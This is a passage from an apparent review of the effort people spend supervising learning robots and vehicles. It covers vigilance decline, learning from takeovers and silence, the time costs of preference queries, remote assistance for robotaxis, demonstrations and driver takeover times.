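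Experience seems to make this worse. In one on-road study in their review, drivers who were used to partial automation spent more time looking at a side task when the automation was on. The low ratings in the study by Stapel and colleagues also came from experienced users. They may have learned to watch efficiently, or that they could get away with watching less.

Disengagement can't easily explain everything, however. The Tesla owners were repeatedly told to stay attentive and had two observers in the car, yet they rated supervising at less than half the workload of driving. In the studies that Vasta and Biondi combined, people looked away more, but their workload didn't fall overall. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own workload by looking for something else to do when supervising is too dull. If so, a driver whose watching contributes 20 points of workload and whose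 phone contributes another 20 might report 40, the same as for manual driving, and we couldn't tell from that total how much effort the watching took.

To separate easy monitoring from absent monitoring, a researcher has to measure the watching itself. The two explanations predict different results:

| Measure | If monitoring is easy | If monitoring is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | Low | Low |
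| Gaze | Stays on the road | Drifts to other things |
| Planted errors | Supervisor catches nearly all | Supervisor misses many |
| Rewarding people for catching errors | Ratings barely change | Ratings and catches both rise |

The most direct test is to have the learner make errors on purpose and count how many the supervisor catches. Suppose an attentive supervisor catches 95 percent of these planted errors and an inattentive one catches 70 percent. With 20 planted errors, the attentive supervisor has a 92 percent chance of missing no more than two, while the inattentive one has less than a 4 percent chance. One long session could therefore be enough to tell them apart. But errors this frequent may make the supervisor more alert. Grier and colleagues note that signals make up 2 to 5 percent of events in a typical laboratory task and may be rarer in real jobs. Spreading the 20 errors over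 several weeks of shifts would be slower but more realistic. For cars, the test would have to be run in a simulator or on a closed track.

Researchers could then compare workload only among people who caught nearly all the planted errors. A workload rating of 20 from such a person would be evidence that monitoring takes little effort.

### Why detection declines

Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at watching even when they are trying, and the answer matters for understanding how a long shift affects them. One theory is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the person can restore it. This theory predicts that workload will be high and that performance will decline faster on harder tasks. Several studies have found this faster decline, and sleep deprivation makes it worse. According to *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual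 discrimination*, performance also drops more when people must hold both positions and words in mind than when they must hold only one of these.

A rival theory is that repetition makes people mindless, so they respond automatically while their attention is elsewhere. The psychologist Ian Robertson and colleagues designed a task to encourage this by having people press a key for every ordinary item and not press it for the rare important one. Absent-minded people did worse on the task, as the theory predicts.

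Grier and colleagues used the factory task to test this theory. Half of their inspectors pressed a key for damaged parts and half pressed it for good ones, as in Robertson's design. If constant pressing makes people mindless, the second group should have reported less workload. The two groups reported almost identical workloads, and worries about their own performance rose by similar amounts in both. This counts against the idea that the inspectors had stopped paying attention. But they rated their workload only once, at the end, and an hour of fighting boredom can feel like hard work even if the mind keeps wandering.

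In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students did a ten-minute online version of Robertson's task, during which they answered 15 prompts about whether their minds were on it. Between the first and last thirds of the task, accuracy fell by about 7 percent and ratings of mind wandering rose by about 26 percent. Students whose mind wandering rose more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes. This doesn't establish which came first, since people may start to daydream because their attention is running out. More motivated students reported a smaller rise in mind wandering, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's.

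Experiments that vary the difficulty of the task have not settled which theory is right. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains that the first theory predicts a greater decline when demands rise, and the second when they fall. Researchers have found both. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which performance fell under low and high demands but held steady under moderate ones, though a later study did not reproduce the result.

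They also describe theories in which attention isn't used up. In one, people continually weigh the benefit of carrying on against the chance to do something more rewarding, perhaps without being aware of it. This fits a supervisor particularly well, because watching a learner is useful less often as the learner improves. The same person may therefore watch a good learner less carefully than a bad one.

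The theories predict different effects from the same shift. If attention runs out, the supervisor feels strain, and rest breaks should help. If attention wanders, the supervisor may miss errors even when the workload is modest. A designer can act on this without choosing a theory, but has to measure missed errors as well as strain.

Some of the decline may come from reluctance to respond rather than failure to notice. Hemmerich and colleagues discuss evidence that people become more reluctant over time, as well as having more lapses. A reluctant safety driver might see the car edging towards the cones but wait longer before deciding that it needed help. Reluctance and inattention have the same effect on a learner that treats the absence of a takeover as information.

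### How a learner uses silence

Expert Intervention Learning, the method that Spencer and colleagues developed, is human-gated: the supervisor decides when to take over and so must keep watching. The learner gives every possible action *a* in every state *s* a cost, Q(s, a), and chooses the action with the lowest cost. A fixed threshold, B, separates acceptable actions from bad ones. The supervisor's behaviour then places three constraints on the costs:

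- If the learner acts and no takeover follows, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- If the learner acts just before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- If the supervisor takes action *a* during a takeover, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

For example, if the car passes the cones on the left and the driver doesn't intervene, the first constraint applies to every steering decision the car made. If the car heads for the trench and the driver grabs the wheel, the second constraint applies to the car's last few decisions before that, and the third applies to the driver's steering back into the lane.

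The software penalises the learner in proportion to how far it breaks each constraint. For the first two, the penalties are max(0, Q(s, a) − B) and max(0, B − Q(s, a)). For the third, the penalty is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions a′. Suppose B is 0 and the driver stays silent as the car passes the cones. If the car's route has a cost of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and training lowers the cost. If the cost is −2, there is no penalty and the learner changes nothing, because silence shows only that an action was good enough.

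Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a model car, a tenth of full size, that chose among 64 short paths. When the expert took over, the software marked the previous 15 steps, or about three metres of driving, as bad. They compared it with copying full demonstrations and with HG-DAgger, a method that copies the expert's recoveries but ignores silence. For a sharp right turn, they counted the records each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and measured how jerkily it steered at the end of training:

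| Method | Records of expert driving | All records | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

Expert Intervention Learning needed far less expert driving than demonstrations did, though HG-DAgger needed even less. The car that copied demonstrations never learned to avoid collisions reliably. On the real car, learning from the expert's silence made the driving smoother. Recoveries are mostly sudden swerves, so a learner that copies only these tends to weave, while one that also uses silence learns which ordinary driving to keep. In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning did better than all the other methods on both counts of records.

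Spencer and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to learn from the times when the supervisor does not intervene. A learner that copies only recoveries may learn to steer away from the trench perfectly and still head for it every time, because nothing penalises it for needing rescue. They prove that a learner can avoid this with even less information than a takeover provides, such as a record of when somebody pressed an emergency stop.

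Getting this information takes effort from the expert, who drove for 311 of the 1,120 records and watched the learner drive for the other 809. The expert spent about 2.6 times as long watching as driving, compared with about 1.5 times with HG-DAgger.

### How inattention becomes approval

Spencer and colleagues' method assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the learner's behaviour stops being acceptable. They tested what happens when this assumption is false, using a simulated expert with an adjustable threshold for stepping in. An expert who stepped in too readily had to drive more, because the learner rarely got far enough into trouble to learn from it. An expert who was too passive gave too little feedback for the learner to learn. In a separate racing game, the expert's inconsistent judgements of similar situations limited how well the learner could perform. The researchers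 acknowledge that supervision with their method "still requires alertness".

A small calculation shows how quickly a lack of alertness spoils the data. Suppose a car passes 1,000 sets of cones and makes a dangerous error at 100 of them. The supervisor never takes over needlessly and catches a proportion *d* of the errors. If *p* is the proportion of passes with an error, here 0.1, then the proportion of silent passes that contain an error is

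p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Information gain in the following table is the average number of bits that the supervisor's response, a takeover or silence, provides about whether a pass contained an error:

| Errors caught | Takeovers | Errors approved by silence | Share of silent passes with an error | Information gain per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.42 bits |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 4.3% | 0.23 bits |
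| 30% | 30 | 70 | 7.2% | 0.11 bits |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10% | 0 bits |

The learner has to learn what an error looks like, but when a supervisor catches only 60 percent of errors, the other 40 percent are labelled "good enough". That share is the same however rare errors become. The supervisor still looks reliable because almost 96 percent of all the silent passes were acceptable. The company pays for the same hours of watching as before but gets about half the information.

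When the cost the learner assigns to an error is near the threshold, the label from each catch raises it and the label from each miss lowers it by the same amount. A supervisor who catches 95 percent of the errors raises the cost 19 times for each time they lower it. At 60 percent the ratio is only 1.5 to 1, and at 30 percent most of the labels lower the cost, which trains the learner to treat the error as acceptable. The learner may then repeat the error more often, under a supervisor who already tends to miss it.

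Late takeovers cause a milder version of the same problem. If the car starts to go wrong 25 steps before the supervisor reacts, and the software marks only the last 15 as bad, the first ten bad steps count as approved. A small correction during those ten steps would have been enough. Marking a longer period as bad would fix this for slow supervisors, but it would also mark good driving as bad when the supervisor is quick.

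One remedy is to treat silence as evidence only when the supervisor was watching. Suppose the driver is looking at the road for 700 of the 1,000 passes and catches 95 percent of errors then, but catches none during the other 300. If one pass in ten contains an error, whether or not the driver is looking, counting every silence as approval would approve about 34 errors. Discarding the silent passes during which the driver looked away would remove 30 of these false approvals, along with 270 correct ones. This is usually worthwhile because correct approvals are plentiful. Eye tracking can't identify a driver who is looking at the road but not paying attention, so the designer would still need planted errors to estimate how much that driver misses.

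## The effort of choosing among options

A supervisor who chooses among options gives the learner an explicit answer, so the learner doesn't have to interpret silence. The supervisor doesn't need to watch the learner between requests, only to answer them. How much effort that takes depends heavily on how the designer builds the requests. Choosing between two words takes about five seconds, while choosing between two one-minute videos takes at least a minute.

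### The parts of a choice

To answer a request, the supervisor has to understand the situation, view each option, compare the options and enter the answer. A rough formula for the time this takes is

T = s + n·v + c(n) + a,

where n is the number of options, s is the time needed to understand the situation, v is the time to view one option, c(n) is the time to compare n options and a is the time to enter the answer.

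When the supervisor only has to pick the best option, only viewing and comparing take more effort as the number of options, n, grows. A person who keeps a running favourite makes n − 1 comparisons, or three for four options. Ranking all the options takes more work. Comparing every pair would take six comparisons for four options and 28 for eight, although a person can rank them with fewer. Entering the answer also takes longer, because the person has to position every option.

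Suppose a remote worker needs 12 seconds to understand a street with cones across it, then one second to view each path, one second per comparison and one second to click. Choosing between two paths takes 16 seconds, and choosing among four takes 20. Suppose another worker compares 30-second videos of a robot arm, watched one after another, and needs only two seconds to understand the task. If comparing and clicking take the same time as before, two videos take 64 seconds and four take 126. Doubling the number of options adds a quarter to the first worker's time but nearly doubles the second's. The designer of the first system should therefore work on showing the scene clearly, and the designer of the second on shortening the videos.

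### Labelling, picking and ranking words

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of question by the time they take as well as by their number. The learner has to work out whether people consider a word positive or negative. It can request a label for one word, a selection from a list, or a ranking of a list. In a selection, the person picks the most positive (or most negative) word and labels it. In a ranking, the person orders the whole list and places a bar between the positive and negative words.

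The learner represents each word as a point in 300-dimensional space and looks for a flat boundary between positive and negative words. The researchers noticed that people's ratings of how positive a word is rise roughly linearly with its distance from the boundary on the positive side. Comparing two positive words therefore also helps locate the boundary. If someone picks "happy" over "fine", the boundary is probably further from "happy" than from "fine". The learner treats a pick as a noisy choice, using the same kind of formula as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and a ranking as a series of picks from a shrinking list.

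A label has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit. A selection from four words has eight possible answers, or three bits. A ranking of four words has 24 possible orders and five places for the bar, which makes 120 answers, or 6.9 bits.

To find out how long the answers take, the researchers recruited people online and gave each of them 20 selections and 20 rankings, with lists of two to eight words. Half of the people started with selections and half with rankings. After the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, 83 people remained for selections and 63 for rankings. The average times in seconds fitted two straight lines:

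- Selection: 4.01 + 0.63n
- Ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n

Each extra word in the list adds about 0.6 seconds to a selection, for reading and comparing. The other four seconds go to everything else, including the label, and don't depend on the list's length. In a ranking, nearly all the time depends on the list's length, because the person has to place each word as well as read it. These are averages, and times for individual answers varied widely. List length explained only 11 percent of the variation in selection times and 37 percent in ranking times.

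The researchers then counted how many questions the learner needed before it classified 75 percent of words correctly. Multiplying the number of questions by the time for each gives the total:

| Question | Time for each | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.53 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
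| Rank four words | 17.32 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest questions but did not take the least time. The learner needed 2.45 times as many selections as rankings, but each ranking took 2.65 times as long as a selection. Selecting was four minutes faster overall, a difference too small to show that it is better in general. Ranking would have been faster if the interface had saved 1.4 seconds on each ranking, and the researchers estimated that ranking yields more bits per second than selecting for lists of the same length.

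Longer lists have diminishing returns. After 1,000 selections, the learner's error was about 20 percent lower with lists of ten words than with lists of two, but each selection from ten takes almost twice as long. Selecting from three words gave the most bits per second. For ranking, the rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list the researchers considered. Choosing questions by this rate cut the learning time by more than 57 percent compared with labels. However, nobody had timed a list of more than eight words, and the formula implies that ranking ten takes 44 seconds. With different assumed response times, the best question was a selection from two words.

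The totals also combine real people's times with simulated people's answers. The program based each simulated answer on a score for the word, drawn from a bell curve with the average and spread of human ratings in an existing dataset. This reproduces people's disagreements about words but not their tiredness or slips. Slips may matter more for ranking than for selection. Of the 101 people who took part, 38 failed at least one of the five ranking checks and 18 failed at least one of the selection checks, although each check had only two words with obvious meanings. The real sessions lasted about 20 minutes on average, including the instructions, so they don't show whether people could keep up the same pace for 51 minutes.

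The comparison with labels is the least certain part, because the study timed only selections and rankings. The figure of 4.37 seconds is probably an extrapolation, since it equals the average of the two formulas' results for a one-word list (4.64 and 4.09). If people could label a word in 2.3 seconds, labelling would take no longer than selecting. That seems possible with one word on the screen and a key for each answer. A designer should time simple labels before replacing them with richer feedback.

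### Questions that people can answer

Some questions are hard to answer however much time the person has. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, a correct choice between reaches at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would halve the possibilities. But nobody can see the difference between those two speeds, so the person can only guess.

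An older method called volume removal can lead the learner to ask people to compare options they can't tell apart. The learner keeps a set of candidate reward functions and looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidates. If p is the probability that the person picks the first of two options, averaged over all the candidates, the question's score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is highest when p is one half. This can happen because the candidates disagree about what the person wants, in which case the question is useful, but it can also happen because the person can't tell the options apart, in which case the answer is useless. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same behaviour twice achieves the highest possible score. They argue that the method works in practice only because the software's search usually settles on some other question first.

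Choosing questions by information gain avoids the problem. The gain from a question is

H(answer) − average of H(answer, given a candidate),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew exactly what the person wanted, in other words the person's own indecision. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

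Suppose the robot has two equally likely candidates, a person who likes fast movement and a person who likes slow movement. With invented figures for how often people pick the option that suits them, the two methods score four questions as follows:

| Speeds shown (metres per second) | Picks the option that suits them | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
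| 4.9 and 5.1 | 52% | 0.5 | 0.0012 bits |
| 4 and 6 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.19 bits |
| 2 and 8 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal gives all four questions the same score, although the last provides about 600 times as much information as the second. Information gain also rules out questions that are easy but pointless. For example, if one option smashes the plate, everybody will reject it, and the learner can already predict this.

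Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people in simulations of a car and a ball-tossing robot, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method each question came from. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, though on the real robot this difference could be due to chance. In the two simulations, they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. The information-gain method therefore both reduced effort and improved learning, at least for people whom the researchers had first asked to rank what mattered to them.

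A system can also let people say that they can't decide. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" button, and assume that people notice a difference between two options only when it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is one unit of reward and the options are equally good, their formula predicts that a person will press the button 46 percent of the time and pick each option 27 percent of the time. In simulations, the button reduced the number of wrong answers. Pressing it also provides information, because it indicates that the two options are worth about the same.

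By this standard, a question is easy if a formula predicts that people will answer it consistently, but the formula may be wrong about a particular person. The learner in *Beyond Labels* also subtracts the person's uncertainty, so it avoids neutral words such as "table". The paper's timing data are somewhat reassuring. After the researchers allowed for the length of the list, people took no longer to answer questions from the 1,000th round than questions from the first five, even though a learner's questions might be expected to involve closer calls and take longer as it improves.

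### Several judgments from one viewing

When viewing takes most of the time, the supervisor can answer several questions about what they have just seen. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compared pairs of side-by-side robot videos on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene, instead of saying which was better overall. In a task where the robot put toast on a plate, people wrote the criteria themselves, and 295 pairs yielded 1,477 judgments, or about five per pair. Collecting each judgment this way was about 1.85 times faster than collecting one overall preference per pair.

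Let V be the time to view a pair of videos and j the time to make one judgment. A single judgment takes V + j, while k judgments on the same pair take an average of V/k + j each. If the speed-up of 1.85 came from five judgments per pair, V was about 1.35 times j. Adding more criteria could then never make judgments more than 2.35 times faster than single ones, because each would still take at least j. The saving would be greater for longer videos, or for people comparing long texts from language models.

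The saving is per judgment, and a pair with five judgments still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one, so whether the extra judgments are worthwhile depends on how much the learner gains. In tests by Torne and colleagues, robots trained on several judgments per pair succeeded 75 percent of the time, averaged over four tasks. Robots trained on one overall preference per pair succeeded 33 percent of the time with the same number of pairs, and 34 percent with many more pairs, enough to roughly match the number of judgments. In the toast task, the robot trained on several judgments per pair succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with two of 20 for the robot trained on 1,492 overall preferences. One task favoured the new method because the robot had to put a cube in a particular bowl, and the other methods gave no way to specify which. Without that task, the averages are 73 percent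 for several judgments per pair and 39 percent for the matched number of overall preferences.

Watching more therefore didn't make up for a vague question. One video might show the robot picking up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another might show it using the spatula but dropping the toast. People asked which is better overall have to weigh hygiene against success, and may weigh them differently the next time. Separate questions are easier to answer and record hygiene and success separately. People could also mark the videos as equal on a criterion, but the software discarded those answers, so the effort of giving them was wasted.

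### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Remote staff for driverless taxis make similar choices about real streets. Some requests have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a car may cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Others are about the car's path. May Mobility told Senator Markey in a letter that when a driving choice may go beyond the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, its staff approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest a choice themselves. The vehicle's software can reject, adjust or delay their suggestions.

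Companies differ in whether they let remote staff move the vehicles. Unlike Tesla's remote staff, those at Aurora and May Mobility cannot drive them at all. At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Advising a car is not always clearly distinct from moving it. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

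*Google's Waymo tells Congress it has never used remote driving* reports Waymo's statement that its agents give guidance within seconds of a request. Companies publish more about connection delay, which is a small part of that time. Waymo gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Even a round trip of half a second is short compared with the time a person needs to understand an unfamiliar street. The delay matters more if the scene is changing, because the worker may be looking at a gap in the traffic that has already closed. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

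The main attraction of having people select among options is that each hour of their work covers more driving. Waymo has roughly 70 agents on duty at any time, supporting cars that drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents work 11,760 hours a week in total, so each hour covers about 340 miles and 34 rides. A safety driver in city traffic might cover 20 miles in an hour.

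Being available also takes effort, however. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, for three or four days at a time. The company restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the workspace, and tells staff to leave their workstations during breaks. May Mobility's staff have to confirm before each shift that they are well rested. The time per answer does not include this waiting. Waiting may take similar effort to monitoring, although a request alerts the worker when there is something to see.

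Sharing staff among many cars also works only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose ten people take 20 seconds per answer, and so can answer 30 requests a minute. If 24 requests arrive each minute, they can keep up, and cars wait only seconds. If requests rise by half, to 36 a minute, the queue grows by six a minute. After 20 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait four minutes.

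On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though this count includes stops in ordinary traffic as well as those caused by dark traffic lights.

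The individual questions were probably easy, but staff had to answer nearly the same one for car after car. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole area as having no power, so that cars there need to request confirmation less often. Marking an area saves effort in the same way as making several judgments about one pair of videos, because a person has to understand the situation only once to inform many decisions.

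People can get even a yes-or-no question wrong, as in the school bus case that Markey's office cites. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for the bus and sent staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt in a crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. In the following months, all seven companies that Markey's office surveyed said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests help when its software is uncertain, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. When a wrong answer could kill someone, a second opinion may be worth the extra few seconds.

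### When no option is right

Unlike the agent in Austin, a supervisor sometimes has no right answer to choose. If cones close both lanes and the car offers only a left-hand and a right-hand path, the supervisor can pick the less dangerous one, but the learner may treat that choice as approval of the path.

In the choice formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, adding the same amount to the reward of every option leaves the probabilities unchanged. If β is 1, a person picks the better of two paths 73 percent of the time whether the paths are worth 6 and 5 or −5 and −6. The learner can therefore infer from the choice which path is better, but not whether both are bad.

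Offering more options makes it more likely that at least one is acceptable. If each path has a 70 percent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, at least one will be acceptable 91 percent of the time with two paths and 99 percent of the time with four. But the same software generates all the paths, so if it hasn't detected the trench, all four may lead into the trench. Options that differ substantially are more likely to include an acceptable one and are easier to compare.

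A better safeguard is to let the supervisor reject every option. *Beyond Labels* does something similar by having people label the word they pick. If the most positive word in a list is "bad", a person picks it and labels it negative. A remote worker could likewise indicate that the left-hand path is the better one but that the car should not take it. The worker would have to judge whether the path is acceptable as well as which path is better. This may take longer, but the learner would get the missing information that neither path is acceptable.

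If the supervisor rejects every option, the car still needs a fallback. Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers a request, and a rejection could trigger the same response. Stopping can cause problems, though, as it did at San Francisco's dark junctions. If remote staff can't get a car moving, somebody has to travel to it, which takes far more effort than choosing an option on a screen.

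The supervisor could also indicate how to improve an option. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers such as "more to the left", which require the supervisor to know the direction of the error but not the exact action. Software learns to predict these answers and uses its predictions to adjust an action repeatedly. To speed up learning by the same amount, this approach needed about a fifth as many answers as good-or-bad ratings in a billiards game, and nearly a tenth as many for a walking robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Demonstrations did no better at billiards, but the walking robot needed only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions, compared with 350 to 500 directional answers. A program supplied the answers in all these comparisons, and a person did so only in a final test on a real robot, so the results show savings in the number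 of answers but not in human time.

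## The effort of demonstrating and taking over

A supervisor who demonstrates has to produce good behaviour, rather than just recognise it as when choosing among options. A recording of a demonstration understates this effort because it shows one complete run and leaves out the practice, the discarded runs and the time spent putting everything back in place. Taking over takes further effort because it starts at a moment the supervisor didn't plan for.

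### The parts of the cost

Before demonstrating a task or taking over, a person has to learn the system's controls, unless they already know them, as a driver knows a car's. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) trained a household robot whose every command consists of 23 numbers, for a wheeled base, a torso, two arms and two grippers. The operator moves two small motorised arms, which the robot's arms copy, and uses a pair of hand controllers for everything else. The left stick moves the base, or turns it if the operator also presses the stick in.

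The physical work is light in any one run but adds up over a hundred runs. In I3L, motors offset the weight of the small arms the operator holds, so the operator doesn't have to support them. The need for attention is harder to reduce. Any lapse during a demonstration is recorded as behaviour for the learner to copy, whereas one during monitoring matters only if the learner errs at that moment.

Some runs fail, and the operator's controllers have one button to save a run and another to discard it. After every run, somebody has to reset the scene by putting the objects and the robot in new starting positions.

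If a demonstrator needs N usable runs, the total time is roughly

T = L + N(d + r) / p,

where L is the time to learn the controls, d is the length of a run, r is the time to reset the scene and p is the share of runs that succeed. Runs in the four household tasks that Ai and colleagues used lasted about 83 seconds on average. Suppose that learning the controls takes 20 minutes, a reset takes one minute and 80 percent of runs succeed. A hundred usable demonstrations then take 5.3 hours, but the learner receives only 2.3 hours of recordings. A study that counts recorded time alone would miss more than half of the effort.

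Resetting the scene on a road means driving back to the cones. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by having a person steer a real car past simulated parked cars about 30 metres apart, so a new obstacle arrived every few seconds and nobody had to move anything. But a safety driver also had to monitor the car throughout, so each hour of demonstration took two hours of people's time.

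### Guiding by hand, remote control and driving

The most direct way to teach a robot arm is to hold it and move it through the task. The demonstrator has little to learn, and the arm can repeat the motion because it has just made it. However, the demonstrator has to push the arm around, and one person can hardly guide two arms and a moving base at once.

With remote control, the demonstrator moves a separate device and the robot follows. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, note that this keeps the motions within what the robot can do and records the robot's own commands. But the usual approach assumes an expert who understands the robot's limits. The device matters too, because moving a small arm whose pose the robot copies is closer to an ordinary movement than pressing keys for up, down, left and right.

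Some researchers collect demonstrations without the robot. The demonstrator does the task holding a device shaped like the robot's gripper, which feels natural and needs almost no training. However, people may move faster than the robot can, or reach where it can't. The recording also contains no robot commands, so software has to infer them.

Demonstrating driving involves familiar controls and light physical work, but the demonstrator doesn't set the pace. Someone demonstrating with a robot arm can stop halfway to think, which leaves a pause in the recording, but a driver approaching cones at 50 kilometres an hour can't, and a failed attempt may end in a crash.

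### Feedback for the demonstrator

Takahashi and colleagues tried to keep the ease of the hand-held device while warning people about motions the robot couldn't follow. Their software first learned from the robot's own movements how it responds to commands. It then predicted where the robot would end up if it tried to copy each step of a demonstration. The feasibility score for a step is

f = the average of exp(−e/σ),

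where e is the gap between the predicted and demonstrated pose, σ sets how strictly the software judges it, and the average covers three directions of position and three of rotation. A score of 1 means that the robot can copy the step exactly. People received this score as colours on a screen after each run, as a vibration in the handle during the run when the score fell to 0.3 or below, or as both.

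Fifteen people took part, five for each kind of feedback. Everyone demonstrated first without feedback, then with it. In one task they moved a peg past an obstacle and into a vial, 30 times under each condition. In the other they traced a circle in eight runs of five laps.

Feedback made the demonstrations easier for the robot to copy in both tasks. In the circle task, though, people with touch feedback alone rated their effort and frustration significantly higher on the NASA-TLX. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that people check their speed continuously when the handle may vibrate at any moment. Adding the screen lowered these ratings. In the peg task, people who had only the screen were the most satisfied with their performance. Those who had both kinds of feedback still tended to prefer the vibration, so a demonstrator may like the kind of feedback that takes more effort.

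These ratings come from groups of five, and the paper presents only the scales with the most notable differences. The effect on the learner is much larger. In the peg task, 15 people gave 450 demonstrations without feedback, and robots trained on them succeeded in none of 150 attempts. The success rate rose to 66 percent with touch feedback, 78 percent with visual feedback and 90 percent with both. Feedback doesn't account for all of the improvement, because people had already practised without it and the training for the feedback groups also ignored steps that the robot couldn't copy.

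### Taking over without preparation

Someone giving a planned demonstration has taken hold of the controls, understood the scene and decided what to do before starting. A supervisor who takes over a car may have to do all of this while it is moving.

The largest body of evidence on how long it takes comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a request or a visible hazard to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 38 metres. Averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same experiment show what changes the time:

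| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 seconds | Six or more |
| Holding a device, such as a tablet | +1.33 seconds | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Looking at something else with hands free | +0.29 seconds | Six or more |
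| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds | Six or more |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds | Six or more |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer |

The first row shows that takeover time is not a reliable measure of effort, because drivers who have longer use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. According to EE World, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Holding a device, however, causes a delay the driver can't avoid, since moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

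Monitoring makes takeovers slightly faster. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues estimated that in an urgent situation, with other conditions equal, drivers who were supposed to monitor their car took over in 1.62 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds for drivers who weren't. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about seven metres in that extra half-second. The stronger reason to have drivers monitor the car is that it may not detect when the driver needs to take over.

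Only five of the 129 experiments used real cars. Studies also tend to leave out people who didn't react, which makes the averages too low. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and identified 23 factors that affect takeover time. They stress that a minority of drivers take far longer than average, so a system designed around the average will give them too little time. In 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds, which suggests that simulator results don't transfer directly to the road.

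*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, differs from the 2019 analysis on two points. It finds that takeover times are 37 percent longer when requests are urgent, and shorter when traffic is heavier. The traffic results may conflict because one analysis compared roads with and without other vehicles that the driver had to consider, while the other compared volumes of traffic. The 2019 result on urgency seems more reliable because it also appears within single experiments, where other conditions stay the same. Both analyses find that drivers who have more time to take over take longer to do so.

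The newer analysis also links shorter takeover times to harder braking and steering, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes. A short takeover time is therefore poor evidence that the driver took over well. Hurrying doesn't necessarily cause the crashes, though, because emergencies produce both quick reactions and rough driving.

### Hands on the wheel and understanding restored

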